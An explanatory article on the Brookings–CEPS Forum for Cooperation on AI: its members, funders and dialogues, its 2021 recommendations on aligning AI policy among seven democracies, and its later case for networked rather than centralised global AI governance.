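# The Brookings–CEPS Forum for Cooperation on AI: its dialogues, reports and influence

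## What the forum is and how it works

The Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) is a standing series of closed discussions on artificial-intelligence policy. Government officials from the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Australia and Singapore meet there with people from companies, universities and civil-society groups. The Brookings Institution, a nonprofit think tank in Washington, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), an independent think tank in Brussels, founded the forum in 2019 and run it together. They have held roundtables since June 2020. The forum does not negotiate agreements or make binding decisions. Its public output is a series of papers, written and signed by the organisers, on how governments might make their AI rules, technical standards and research programmes fit together.

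### Founding and membership

*Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), the forum's first long publication, sets out the founders' reasoning. Governments had at first focused on industrial competitiveness and research funding, but were now also weighing AI's risks to safety and fundamental rights. Both concerns cross borders. For instance, if each country writes its own rules, a firm may have to build a separate version of its system for each market, a cost that is hardest on small firms. Brookings and CEPS thought the subject needed deeper study than it was getting. They had already been looking at transatlantic cooperation together, and Brookings describes the forum as an outgrowth of that work.

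That origin explains why the first members were Canada, the EU, the UK and the US. Australia, Japan and Singapore had joined by October 2021, and the membership has stayed at seven since. Kerry and colleagues justify the selection partly on the grounds that the seven produce almost half of the world's GDP and have most of its AI research, talent and commerce. They also point to trade and security ties and to "common democratic values". The forum's reports use the term "like-minded governments" for democracies that share broad principles on AI. The forum chose such governments deliberately, since one reason Kerry and colleagues gave for cooperating was the use of AI by "techno-authoritarian regimes", with China as their example. No African, Latin American or South Asian government has a regular place, although the forum has discussed policy in Africa and Latin America.

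The forum is a track 1.5 dialogue, in which serving officials and outside experts hold unofficial talks that do not commit governments to anything. Track 1 meetings are for officials only, while track 2 meetings include no official government representatives. Brookings also runs a track 2 dialogue, a long-standing exchange on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which it describes in *From Geneva* (2026). On the forum's own pages, Brookings refers instead to "multistakeholder roundtables" and CEPS to a "multi-stakeholder" forum. That term accurately describes the mix of participants but does not indicate that the talks are unofficial. Kerry and colleagues also apply it to the Global Partnership on AI, which governments set up.

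### The people who run it

The recurring organisers in the forum's early years were Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Andrea Renda, a group with some ties to the governments it convened. Kerry, a lawyer at Brookings, had been general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce, where he led the Obama administration's work on consumer privacy. Meltzer, also at Brookings, was a former Australian trade negotiator and diplomat. At the time of the 2021 report, he sat on two Australian advisory bodies, one on data and one on the country's AI action plan. Renda led the CEPS unit on regulation and the digital economy and is now the institute's director of research.

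Meltzer has since left Brookings. He was still a senior fellow there on 21 October 2025, when Broadband Breakfast reported on a panel he joined (*American AI in a Changing World*, 2025). In February 2026, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues thanked him for work done "during his tenure" in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026). Elham Tabassi now leads the forum with Kerry and Renda. Brookings (2025) announced her appointment in January 2025, after a career at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, where she had been chief AI adviser. She was also on the first leadership team of the US AI Safety Institute (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Andrew Wyckoff is not listed among the co-leaders but regularly co-writes the forum's papers, including the February 2026 report.

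### How a dialogue runs

The meeting of 31 March 2026 followed the usual cycle. It was about diffusion, meaning how far and how evenly AI spreads through an economy. Before the meeting, the organisers sent participants a briefing guide, later published as Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* (2026). The guide reviewed the evidence on AI and productivity by country and sector, and set out four rival accounts of how adoption might go. In one, AI mainly helps ordinary workers do common tasks better, and in another, the gains stay with firms that already have good data, skills and management. The guide then listed fourteen discussion questions, including when governments should buy AI systems, buy services or build shared components.

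The talks took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people report what was said in a meeting but not who said it. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to running such meetings by the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that the rule may help participants speak freely. For example, an official can try out an idea without committing a ministry to it.

Afterwards the organisers published an anonymised summary under the guide. One participant argued that most of AI's economic value will come from its users rather than its producers. Several doubted that governments can pick "strategic sectors" in advance, while others defended the practice as a way to spread benefits to the rest of the economy. They did not settle this, but they agreed that counting firms that have "adopted AI" is too shallow a measure, because it lumps light chatbot use together with real changes in production.

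The forum develops some dialogue topics into longer papers. AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on, was the theme of a dialogue in July 2025 and of the full report that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues published seven months later. The dialogues are held behind closed doors, but the forum also takes part in public events. Between the dialogue and the report, it held a public conference in Washington, which Brookings presented in the context of American plans to export complete packages of AI technology and other countries' interest in "sovereign AI". It also helped to curate an international AI summit in Brussels in December 2025 (Forum Europe, *Reflect on the International AI Summit 2025*, 2025).

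This record has two weaknesses as evidence of the forum's influence. First, the summaries rarely distinguish officials from executives or academics, so "one participant" might be a regulator or an employee of a regulated company. Second, the published guides differ somewhat from the versions officials read beforehand. The March guide recommends a report dated 13 April, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the guide for a dialogue on 23 July 2026, mentions European rules taking effect on 2 August. The organisers evidently revise the guides after the meetings, so a phrase in a published guide is poor evidence that officials saw it before they spoke.

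### The bodies it talks about

The forum makes no decisions, so its ideas can matter only if someone elsewhere adopts them. Five other institutions and processes recur in its work.

- The OECD AI Principles are non-binding standards for trustworthy AI, first adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024 under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies.
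- The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Kerry and colleagues trace to a G7 agreement of 2018, brings governments and outside experts together on practical projects and has since entered an integrated partnership with the OECD.
- The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and later a reporting framework, run by the OECD, in which companies describe their own practices.
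- The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.
- AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks; Britain and the United States set up the first ones, and several countries have linked theirs in a network.

### How the agenda moved

Accounts differ on how many roundtables the forum held in its early period. Kerry and colleagues count eight in the 12 months from June 2020. CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report “Strengthening international cooperation on AI”* (2021) gives nine in 16 months, and Brookings gives nine in the first 18. These figures are consistent if each period starts with the first roundtable in June 2020 rather than the forum's founding in 2019. In that case, the forum had held eight roundtables by the middle of 2021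 and a ninth by that October, and it held no tenth before the end of the year.

The forum then met less often. Brookings lists dialogues 15 to 29, from October 2022 to March 2026, with four a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025 if dialogue 24, on AI safety institutes, is counted in 2024. The list dates that dialogue to November 2025, but it comes between meetings of October 2024 and February 2025, and its participants were looking ahead to the institutes' first network meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. Two more dialogues followed in 2026, one in April on mapping the many instruments of AI governance and the one in July on that summer's summits. The July meeting appears to be the latest with a public record.

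Participants in the first nine roundtables compared national AI policies and looked for ways to work together on standards and research. On 18 October 2022 they still focused mainly on regulation, discussing Canada's AI bill and the EU AI Act's rules on conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. In December they turned to general-purpose AI, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dialogue on 2 May 2023 was entirely about generative AI, and participants discussed whether legislators should write laws specifically for AI or laws that apply to any technology.

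The forum then extended its dialogues to more regions. Participants had already raised the inclusion of poorer countries in March 2023, during a session on the UN's Global Digital Compact. On 7 February 2024 they discussed the AI strategies of Nigeria, Senegal, Egypt, Rwanda, Kenya, Tanzania and the African Union, and asked how their own governments could give the Global South a larger role in making policy. A dialogue on Latin America followed a year later.

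From mid-2025 the dialogues dealt more with the economics and physical infrastructure of AI. The sovereignty dialogue of 23 July 2025 covered open and proprietary models and control over each layer of the "AI stack", which runs from chips and data centres up to applications. The dialogue of 18 November 2025 was about energy, a subject on which the organisers were revising their earlier view. In a 2022 paper they had noted that AI might come to use a great deal of electricity, but the International Energy Agency was then reporting flat demand from data centres. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) write in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* that the picture has "changed dramatically". They report that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that the agency's base case is 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The diffusion dialogue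 of March 2026 was about who gains from AI once it is in use.

The forum has continued to discuss regulation, and in May 2025 it held a session on the HAIP reporting framework. But while it initially focused on how seven governments could align their rules, it now spends much of its time on power supplies, ownership and growth, where the same governments often compete.

### Who pays

The 2021 report lists fourteen donors to Brookings, ten of them companies, including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. The US State Department, part of one of the seven participating governments, is also on the list. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were also donor members of CEPS. These are gifts to the institutions, and the disclosure doesn't show the amounts or how much, if any, went to the forum. The forum's 2026 papers list Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as "general, unrestricted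 donors" to Brookings, meaning the companies did not tie their money to a particular project.

Brookings and CEPS declare a commitment to "quality, independence, and impact", state that no donation influenced the findings, and attribute the conclusions to the authors alone. Companies that may face regulation help fund the hosts, and industry takes part in the discussions. Outsiders have little means of checking whether this affects the work, because the Chatham House rule conceals who argued for what. Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, the project's main page, names the seven governments but none of the companies that attend. Unrestricted funding makes it less likely that a donor bought a particular conclusion, but it does less to answer the vaguer worry that a think tank will avoid proposals its regular funders would hate.

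The energy paper is a fair place to look for donor influence, because all four of the donors it discloses build or run enormous data centres. Tanner and colleagues nonetheless criticise them, calling corporate disclosures of AI's environmental impact inconsistent and often incomplete and pointing to missing detail in Microsoft's and Meta's reports. Yet they conclude by asking for "greater transparency and consistency" and do not propose a legal duty to report. A sceptic could attribute that restraint to the donors, but it is also what one would expect of a paper that began as a briefing for officials from seven governments, written to open a discussion among people who disagree.

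## The 2021 progress report and its fifteen recommendations

In the forum's October 2021 report, Kerry and colleagues argued that governments could align their AI policies more easily while those policies were new than after each legislature had passed its own law. They also expected cooperation to go further than usual because AI had fewer ties to old legal traditions than most subjects of regulation. Because countries differ in their laws, economies and priorities, they wrote that cooperation should not mean "complete global harmonization". Governments would agree on the basics, such as what counts as AI and how to assess its risks, while still competing to find the best solutions.

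The OECD has a scale for international regulatory cooperation, meaning the ways governments make their rules work together. Exchanging information is the lightest form, and Kerry and colleagues place the forum's own dialogues there. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests, requires more, and harmonisation through a supranational body requires the most. Several of the report's fifteen recommendations need little more than a structured exchange of experience.

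The report is easily confused with *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, a paper Meltzer and Kerry published through Brookings in February 2021. In that paper they advised the new Biden administration and named two challenges to American leadership in AI: China, and "prescriptive regulation" by other governments that might stifle innovation and discriminate against US firms. By October, writing with colleagues from CEPS, Meltzer and Kerry were treating the EU's draft AI Act as one of the two leading examples of AI policy. Their advice on method changed less. In February they had advised Washington to "play the field" and take each issue to whichever forum suited it, an early version of the distributed governance that Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues later defended in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025).

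### The argument for cooperating

Kerry and colleagues give seven reasons for cooperation, but most of the weight falls on three premises:

- AI research gains from scale, because data, computing power and skilled people are expensive to duplicate.
- Divergent rules are costly, especially for small firms.
- Democracies already share principles for trustworthy AI, so they have something to build rules on.

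The other reasons mostly extend these. Joint work on climate or pandemics builds on the point about scale, open trade on the point about costs, and a common response to China on the point about principles.

The report has decent evidence for its argument about scale. International teams wrote 27.8% of AI papers in 2019, and the computing power behind the largest experiments was doubling every 3.4 months. On costs, Kerry and colleagues add a point about specialised firms to the familiar one about building a version for every market. A product might combine a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France, but only if the rules let those parts cross borders. The premise about principles is true but supports the case for cooperation less than it seems to. Forty-two countries had signed the OECD's AI principles by then, but Kerry and colleagues concede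 that agreeing on how to carry them out will be harder.

Kerry and colleagues wrongly credit the OECD with the one large figure in their argument, an estimate that regulatory divergence in finance costs about US$780 billion a year, or 5 to 10% of financial institutions' turnover. Their endnote cites IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018). IFAC, the global body for accountants, ran a survey with Business at OECD (BIAC), which represents business to the OECD but is not part of it. They asked more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at large financial institutions what divergence cost them, and inferred the total from the answers. The progress report's claim that small firms suffer more comes from the same survey.

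The figure is an estimate by people who bear the cost, published by organisations that were campaigning for more alignment. It may still be roughly right, but it describes an industry with many existing national rules, and AI had hardly any in 2021. The survey makes it plausible that divergence costs money, though it does not measure how much it would cost in AI.

### What the report recommends

Kerry and colleagues promise a timeframe for each recommendation. They don't quite deliver one.

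| Area | Recommendation | Timing in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | R1. Commit to considering international cooperation when drafting AI policy | Soon, by single governments; a joint declaration later |
| | R2. Refine a common approach to responsible AI | Short term |
| | R3. Agree on a common, technology-neutral definition of AI | Fairly short term |
| | R4. Agree on the outline of a risk-based approach | General agreement soon; risk classes later |
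| | R5. Set redlines, meaning uses of AI to prohibit outright | A short list first, then additions |
| | R6. Cooperate sector by sector | Soon in health care, transport and finance |
| | R7. Build a joint platform for regulatory experiments | Short term |
| | R8. Exchange practices on governments' own use of AI | Short term to begin |
| | R9. Cooperate on accountability, such as audits and market oversight | None given |
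| Data | R10. Assess AI's impact on international data governance | None given |
| Standards and trade | R11. Develop standards step by step, starting with terminology | None given |
| | R12. Coordinate on standards while encouraging Chinese participation | None given |
| | R13. Extend trade rules on standards from goods to services | Trade agreements first, then the WTO |
| | R14. Pay for wider participation in standards bodies | None given |
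| Joint research | R15. Develop criteria and governance for large research projects | Near term |

R10 is mostly about how data rules affect AI research, though its title suggests the reverse. Medical researchers, for example, may be unable to pool patient records across borders. Kerry and colleagues want governments to find out where this happens and to fund privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which analyse data without exposing the personal information in it. In federated learning, for instance, each organisation trains a shared model on its own data without handing it over. Ten pharmaceutical companies agreed in 2019 to pool clinical-trial data this way.

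### A common definition and a common idea of risk

R3, on defining AI, comes early because a definition sets the reach of every rule that uses it. The seven governments' definitions already differed. Canada's directive on automated decisions defined AI by comparison with "biological brainpower", Japan's contract guidelines described it as a series of software technologies, and the EU's draft law referred to an annex listing particular techniques. A narrow definition lets regulators target the methods that worry them, such as machine learning, but it goes out of date quickly and developers can escape it by mixing techniques. Kerry and colleagues therefore prefer a broad definition, close to one from OECD experts that covers any machine-based system producing predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set.

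A broad definition covers much harmless software, so it is only workable if something else narrows the rules. R4 narrows them through a risk-based approach, under which the demands on a system rise with the harm its use could do. The EU's draft had four classes, from minimal to unacceptable risk. In the United States, the White House budget office had issued guidance that agencies should decide which risks were acceptable, and NIST was writing a voluntary framework for managing them.

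Kerry and colleagues saw that governments would still have to settle which risks count, whether to sort systems into classes at all, and what kind of assessment each class needs. Governments would also have to decide whether to compare an AI system with perfection or with the human process it replaces. As a modest first step, the report suggests an international register showing how each country classifies each use of AI. Developers could use it even if the classifications never converged.

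### One hiring tool under two systems

In *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, Engler (2023) set out what the EU and the U.S. would each ask of a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. This is a test of R4 by a co-author of the 2021 report.

The draft AI Act that Engler analysed listed hiring as a high-risk use. Before selling a hiring tool, a company would have to meet standards for data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination. It would also have to document the system, keep records, manage risks and provide for human oversight. It would then attest to all this in a conformity assessment, which the Commission's proposal let companies carry out themselves for most high-risk uses of this sort, and enter the tool in a public EU database. Fines could reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

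In the United States, the company can mostly start selling the tool right away. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, can act if the tool discriminates. It can also require some transparency and a non-AI alternative for applicants with disabilities. These powers come from laws that Congress did not write for algorithms, and they cover only some of the AI principles the White House had endorsed.

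Both systems are "risk-based", and Engler found nearly perfect overlap in their stated principles, but they can still lead to opposite results. A tool that treats every applicant fairly but has no technical file would pass in the US and fail in the EU. A tool with full European paperwork would probably still fail in the US if a court found it discriminatory. The EU draft's test is danger to safety and fundamental rights, while the American guidance's test is whether expected costs exceed expected benefits, so cheaper recruitment counts in the tool's favour in the US.

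The conflict also affects supply chains. Engler imagines a European developer who adapts an American company's language model, available only over the internet, to assess cover letters. The developer must show that the product is robust and explainable, but can't inspect the model that performs most of the task. A shared commitment to "risk" does not make this kind of international assembly of parts legal, although the 2021 report expressed hope for it.

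Engler points out that firms already tailor many such models to particular countries and languages, so a second set of rules adds less cost than it would for a product sold unchanged everywhere. This weakens the report's premise about costs, at least for this kind of AI. The premise is stronger for physical goods such as medical devices, where American manufacturers often build to the stricter European rules and sell the same product at home.

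Assessments of the gap between EU and US AI regulation have varied. In February 2022, Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation* cited new rules and appointments under Biden as signs that US policy was moving closer to the EU's. Engler was more pessimistic a year later. More recently, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026) pointed to American states that are passing laws similar to Europe's despite a presidential order meant to stop them. Illinois, for instance, now requires independent safety audits. In a companion summary, the center concluded that the two sides diverge "far less than conventional wisdom suggests". That may be true for the most advanced models, but California's law covers only their developers and would not change the situation Engler described for an ordinary hiring-software firm.

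R4 is best read as a starting point, then, and a cheap one. Governments can endorse it without changing a single rule.

### Redlines and sandboxes

R5 is more demanding, since a ban is hard to weaken through interpretation. Kerry and colleagues suggest starting the list of banned uses with generalised social scoring by governments and adding others as agreement grows. They also want the list to serve as a "collective counterpoint" to China's use of AI for social control. But the uses that are easy to agree on are ones no member government much wants. Remote facial recognition in public places is harder, because police forces in democracies do want it, and the EU's own draft ban included important exceptions. The ban on manipulative AI raises a different problem, because many consumer apps manipulate people a little and someone has to decide where manipulation becomes unacceptable.

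R7 is about regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a firm tests a product with the regulator before or while the ordinary rules apply. Sandboxes are slow and expensive to run, and regulators had no international guide to running them well. The report proposes a shared repository where regulators would post their designs and results. If governments later aligned their criteria, a firm might complete a trial in one country and use the result in others.

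The repository would be useful even if governments agreed on nothing else. The shared trial would be much harder to arrange, because "sandbox" refers to quite different schemes. The US consumer-finance regulator could suspend certain requirements for up to two years, whereas the EU's draft allowed experiments only before deployment and under strict supervision. It is hard to see how a European regulator could conclude from a pass in the American scheme that a product met European law.

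### Standards, trade and the Chinese delegates

Standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and IEEE write voluntary technical standards, which laws and contracts often refer to. The EU's draft AI Act made these standards especially valuable because a company that followed the right one would be presumed to comply with the Act. Industry leads this work in the forum's seven jurisdictions, while the state leads it in China. Officials in several capitals feared that China would use the bodies to spread standards that suited its own companies.

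Kerry and colleagues found little sign of that happening. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, IEEE admits individuals based on their expertise, and proposals without technical merit had made little progress. Some Chinese delegates had reportedly made useful contributions. Kerry and colleagues admit that this evidence is anecdotal. In R12 they therefore recommend that the seven governments encourage Chinese participation and agree on trade and other measures to penalize anyone who uses the bodies to stall the work.

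The two halves of R12 conflict. Elsewhere the report warns governments not to increase geopolitical competition inside standards bodies, because it would damage the technical work. Trade penalties for bad behaviour in a committee would increase that competition, and somebody would have to decide whether a slow delegate was obstructive or merely careful. R13 goes further and suggests that governments consider linking participation in standards work to compliance with WTO commitments. Its main proposal is more straightforward and addresses a gap in WTO rules, which require members to base technical regulations on international standards but apply only to goods, while most AI is a service.

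### The joint research project

R15 grew out of an idea in the February paper: if governments can't settle their differences in the abstract, they might settle them by building something together. A shared project would force them to agree on data, risk and ethics for one concrete purpose. Kerry and colleagues set six criteria. The project should

1. address a problem of global significance;
2. need resources on a scale that justifies pooling;
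3. produce a public good that companies would not supply;
4. serve as a test bed for rules;
5. have an impact that participants can assess;
6. be open to non-governmental partners, although governments would start it.

The progress report took as its models the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station. It acknowledged that these projects had flourished in the 1990s, when international relations were friendlier.

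On 10 February 2022 the forum held a roundtable to choose a subject. According to Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground*, participants considered climate change, public health, PETs and better measurement of the economy. The working paper that followed recommended using AI to monitor and manage climate change, and developing PETs faster. It had appeared by November 2022, according to a catalogue entry for Brookings' *Global AI cooperation on the ground* (2022). Climate change fits the criteria well, but PETs fit less neatly because companies already had commercial reasons to develop them, as the 2021 report's examples show. PETs would still have eased the data problem in R10.

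The EU and the US later agreed to similar work on both of the forum's subjects. In December 2022 they agreed to a joint pilot of PETs for health and medicine, and on 27 January 2023 they announced joint AI research on climate forecasting, emergency response, medicine, electric grids and agriculture. But Engler also reports that they had committed to work on privacy-protecting AI in September 2021, at the first meeting of their Trade and Technology Council. That was a month before the forum's report came out, so for PETs, at least, the forum was recommending something already under way.

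It is unclear what these projects produced. Political conditions have since changed, and the Atlantic Council describes "unprecedented concern" in Europe about the prospects for cooperation with the second Trump administration. The projects were also part of a two-party research arrangement, which falls far short of a CERN-style collaboration among seven governments.

The larger idea reappeared in later papers. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a multilateral institute for like-minded countries. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argued for pooled computing and cited CERN and Airbus as precedents. Its partners are mid-sized economies that want to avoid dependence on the leading AI powers, including the United States, which in 2021 was a natural founder of such a project.

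### A club of rich democracies

All fifteen recommendations are addressed first to seven wealthy governments, and it is fair to ask what authority they have to set terms for others. Countries outside the group will buy and use AI systems built to its definitions and risk classes without having had a say in either. The report argues, partly on practical grounds, that governments with so much in common can agree on more, and sooner, than a universal body could. It also offers outsiders some help through R14, which would fund standards meetings in poorer countries, and R15, which would make the results of joint research available to them.

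The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, wrote its AI principles first, and the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, then based its own on them. This precedent supports the report's approach, but principles are easy to adopt because they commit countries to little. For binding rules, the report's argument for acting early counts against it. If alignment is easiest before policies are fixed, countries that join later will find the important choices already made, and travel grants to attend standards meetings won't let them change those choices.

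China is a separate difficulty because it is too large in AI to ignore. The 2021 report criticises Chinese surveillance and industrial policy at length, but it also calls China a "needed partner" on global problems and does not rule out cooperation. The forum discussed the matter on 8 December 2021, and *Can Democracies Cooperate with China on AI Research?* (Sheehan, Kerry and Meltzer, 2023) covers it more fully. According to Brookings' summary of the paper, China and the United States were by then each other's largest research collaborators in AI, and China was also a major partner of each of the forum's other six members. Sheehan, Kerry and Meltzer proposed "rebalancing" these ties according to risk, and thought this would often stop short of complete disengagement.

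Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links* (2023) reported that the paper recommended that institutions, at a minimum, review partnerships with seven Chinese universities close to the military. The paper also recommended that researchers check whether a joint project would give Chinese partners know-how they couldn't get from the project's published results. Most contentiously, it suggested that universities consider screening out high-risk students, such as members of the Chinese Communist Party, which has nearly 100 million members. But it would keep conferences open and allow American corporate labs to remain in China, and it called for guidelines rather than laws.

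The seven governments have a different role here than they had in 2021. If the US alone cut back, Chinese researchers could turn to Europe, so restrictions only work when allies join in. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, welcomed the attention to alignment but called the paper "US-centric". He thought Europe would do better to invest in its own technology than to limit the exchange of ideas. This is a serious problem for a like-minded group, because its members may share values and still disagree about how to respond to China's rise.

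Sorting cooperation by subject may work better than sorting it by type of government. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and others, takes this approach to safety research, arguing that the risks and benefits of working with a rival depend on the topic. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving beyond competition* (2024) applies it globally to fields such as agriculture, health care and the environment. The 2023 China paper comes close to this position because it also judges projects by what they would transfer. Governments have also begun to act on it. Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, US Treasury officials signalled that the two leaders would discuss cooperation on AI security and threats from non-state actors, according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Washington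 evidently did not think that talking to like-minded governments was enough on this subject.

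## The case for many linked institutions instead of one global body

The forum's 2021 report covered how seven governments might align their rules, but left open who should govern AI for everyone else. Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff took up that question in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, which Brookings published on 10 February 2025, as leaders gathered in Paris for an AI summit. They defend distributed governance, in which many linked institutions share the work without a central body above them. They consider attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to the technology, and would rather add to the existing mix of G7 codes, OECD principles, safety institutes and standards committees than simplify it.

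### The rival proposal

The alternative is a single agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed one in spring 2023 for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon backed the idea. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), interest in a single institution had faded, and many people expected several overlapping ones. Kerry and colleagues were therefore arguing against a position that had lost much of its support.

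The idea of a single global body has since regained some support. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for the world to regulate AI much as it regulates nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The same week, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had managed before, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. Altman also spoke at the UN that month and asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels between governments, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). Several bodies could share this work.

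### How the forum's authors reached their view

The argument first appeared a year before the paper, in *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024), a response to an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI. The advisory body wanted a global framework with seven layers of functions, from scientific consensus up to compliance and accountability, but left open whether one institution or a network should perform them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues called for a "distributed and iterative" approach, in which existing efforts would run in parallel, guided by a vision that the UN and its members would set out.

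On 9 May 2024 the forum's leaders presented a "recipe for global governance" to its participants, who compared a networked approach with a new international body. Brookings doesn't record which they preferred. The authors had already published their position ten weeks earlier, so it did not originate in the dialogue. The US government was also sceptical of new UN institutions by then, according to a confidential American paper described by Lynch (2024) in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*.

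That August, *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024) warned the UN against forming a "superstructure" over the existing networks and advised it to focus on access to AI and on building skills in poorer countries. This was a smaller role than the authors had proposed for the UN in February.

### Who would do what

The 2025 paper describes several functions of AI governance and the bodies that perform them. Kerry and colleagues say it is too early to chart the field precisely, and many bodies appear under more than one function.

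| Function | Main bodies | Their part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting new initiatives | G7 | Agrees on principles and codes, which the OECD, the G20 and others then spread |
| Understanding AI | OECD, GPAI, a planned UN scientific panel | Build a shared account of what AI can do and what it risks |
| Assessing risk and safety | AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office, company consortia | Test models and develop common methods |
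| Making national rules fit together | Standards bodies, bilateral talks, trade agreements | Agree on terms, technical standards and approaches to risk |
| Widening access to AI | UN, development banks, aid programmes, companies, philanthropies | The UN convenes; the others mostly pay and build |

The network of institutions has no clear equivalent to the top layers of the UN body's list, compliance and accountability. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow the G7 code, and the European Commission enforces the EU's own law. Beyond these, Kerry and colleagues mention company consortia that test models for compliance with the G7's principles, which leaves the industry partly checking itself.

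### Does AI change too fast for one institution?

Kerry and colleagues start from how little anyone knows about advanced AI, quoting an international expert panel's finding that developers "still understand little" about how their general-purpose models operate. They add that a model can gain abilities after release, when other firms train it further on their own data. Rules written for one generation of models may therefore not cover the risks of the next. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil also doubts that a single agency could deal with such varied problems and recommends updating the UN's existing institutions instead.

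The paper's main evidence that a network can move quickly is the response to ChatGPT. Between May and November 2023, governments launched the Hiroshima process, obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, signed the Bletchley Declaration and adopted the G7 code of conduct. A treaty negotiation would probably take longer. But these were declarations and promises, and the OECD did not publish the first company reports under the code until May 2025, two years after the process began.

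The comparison with a slow central body also confuses the time it takes to set up an institution with how quickly it can act afterwards. The 2024 commentary described setting up bodies like the IAEA as "the work of decades", but the agency was founded in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Its inspection system took decades, since it depends largely on a 1968 treaty that states supplemented in the 1990s. An AI agency might be just as slow to acquire real powers. Once it had them, though, it could revise technical rules without a new treaty, perhaps faster than a dozen committees that have to keep up with one another. The pace of AI is therefore a good reason to act before an agency exists, but a weaker reason never to create one.

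### Do the widest forums share the least ground?

The second premise is that countries' interests differ. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and many poorer countries care more about getting access to it than about its dangers. Kerry and colleagues conclude, as the forum's 2021 report did, that like-minded governments can agree on more than a universal body can.

Recent diplomacy mostly supports the case for many linked institutions. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul Declaration that followed. In 2024 a draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact proposed a fund for AI skills and access under the UN Secretariat, but the General Assembly adopted only a call for "international partnerships". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country in the UN's new Global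 Dialogue brings legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

A small group's agreement is of limited use, however, if the danger comes from someone outside it. Kerry and colleagues accept this for military AI, where they think no broader consensus can form until the US and China agree. A universal forum might also achieve something important even if its members agree on very little. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested at the UN in September 2026 that governments begin with narrow agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would cover far less than the G7 code, but it would address one of the worst risks.

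### The internet as a model

The third premise is that linked institutions offer diversity, redundancy and resilience. Kerry and colleagues draw this idea from the internet and include a map of its main cables as "both a metaphor and a representation" of AI governance. Internet traffic can take another route when a connection fails. Similarly, governments can continue talks in the G7 or a standards committee if they stall at the UN.

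Kerry and colleagues' main institutional example is ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet names and numbers. After the US government decided to give up its role, a new scheme made ICANN's board accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet". The paper discloses that Kerry worked on this change, first as an official and later at the law firm that advised on the new scheme. He and his colleagues see ICANN as proof that people outside government can run an international system that lasts. They concede that AI raises much broader policy questions and needs more government involvement. They also concede that network effects have magnified the spread of harmful information, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet after it was built.

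These concessions weaken the argument more than the paper suggests. If the internet's builders created problems for their successors by putting off security, a governance network that puts off enforcement could do the same. The analogy is also weak because governance institutions can't replace one another as internet routes can. Internet routes are interchangeable because every network uses the same basic protocol and each packet of data has a destination. An OECD report can't replace a European fine, and if the EU stopped enforcing its AI Act, no other institution would take over the work.

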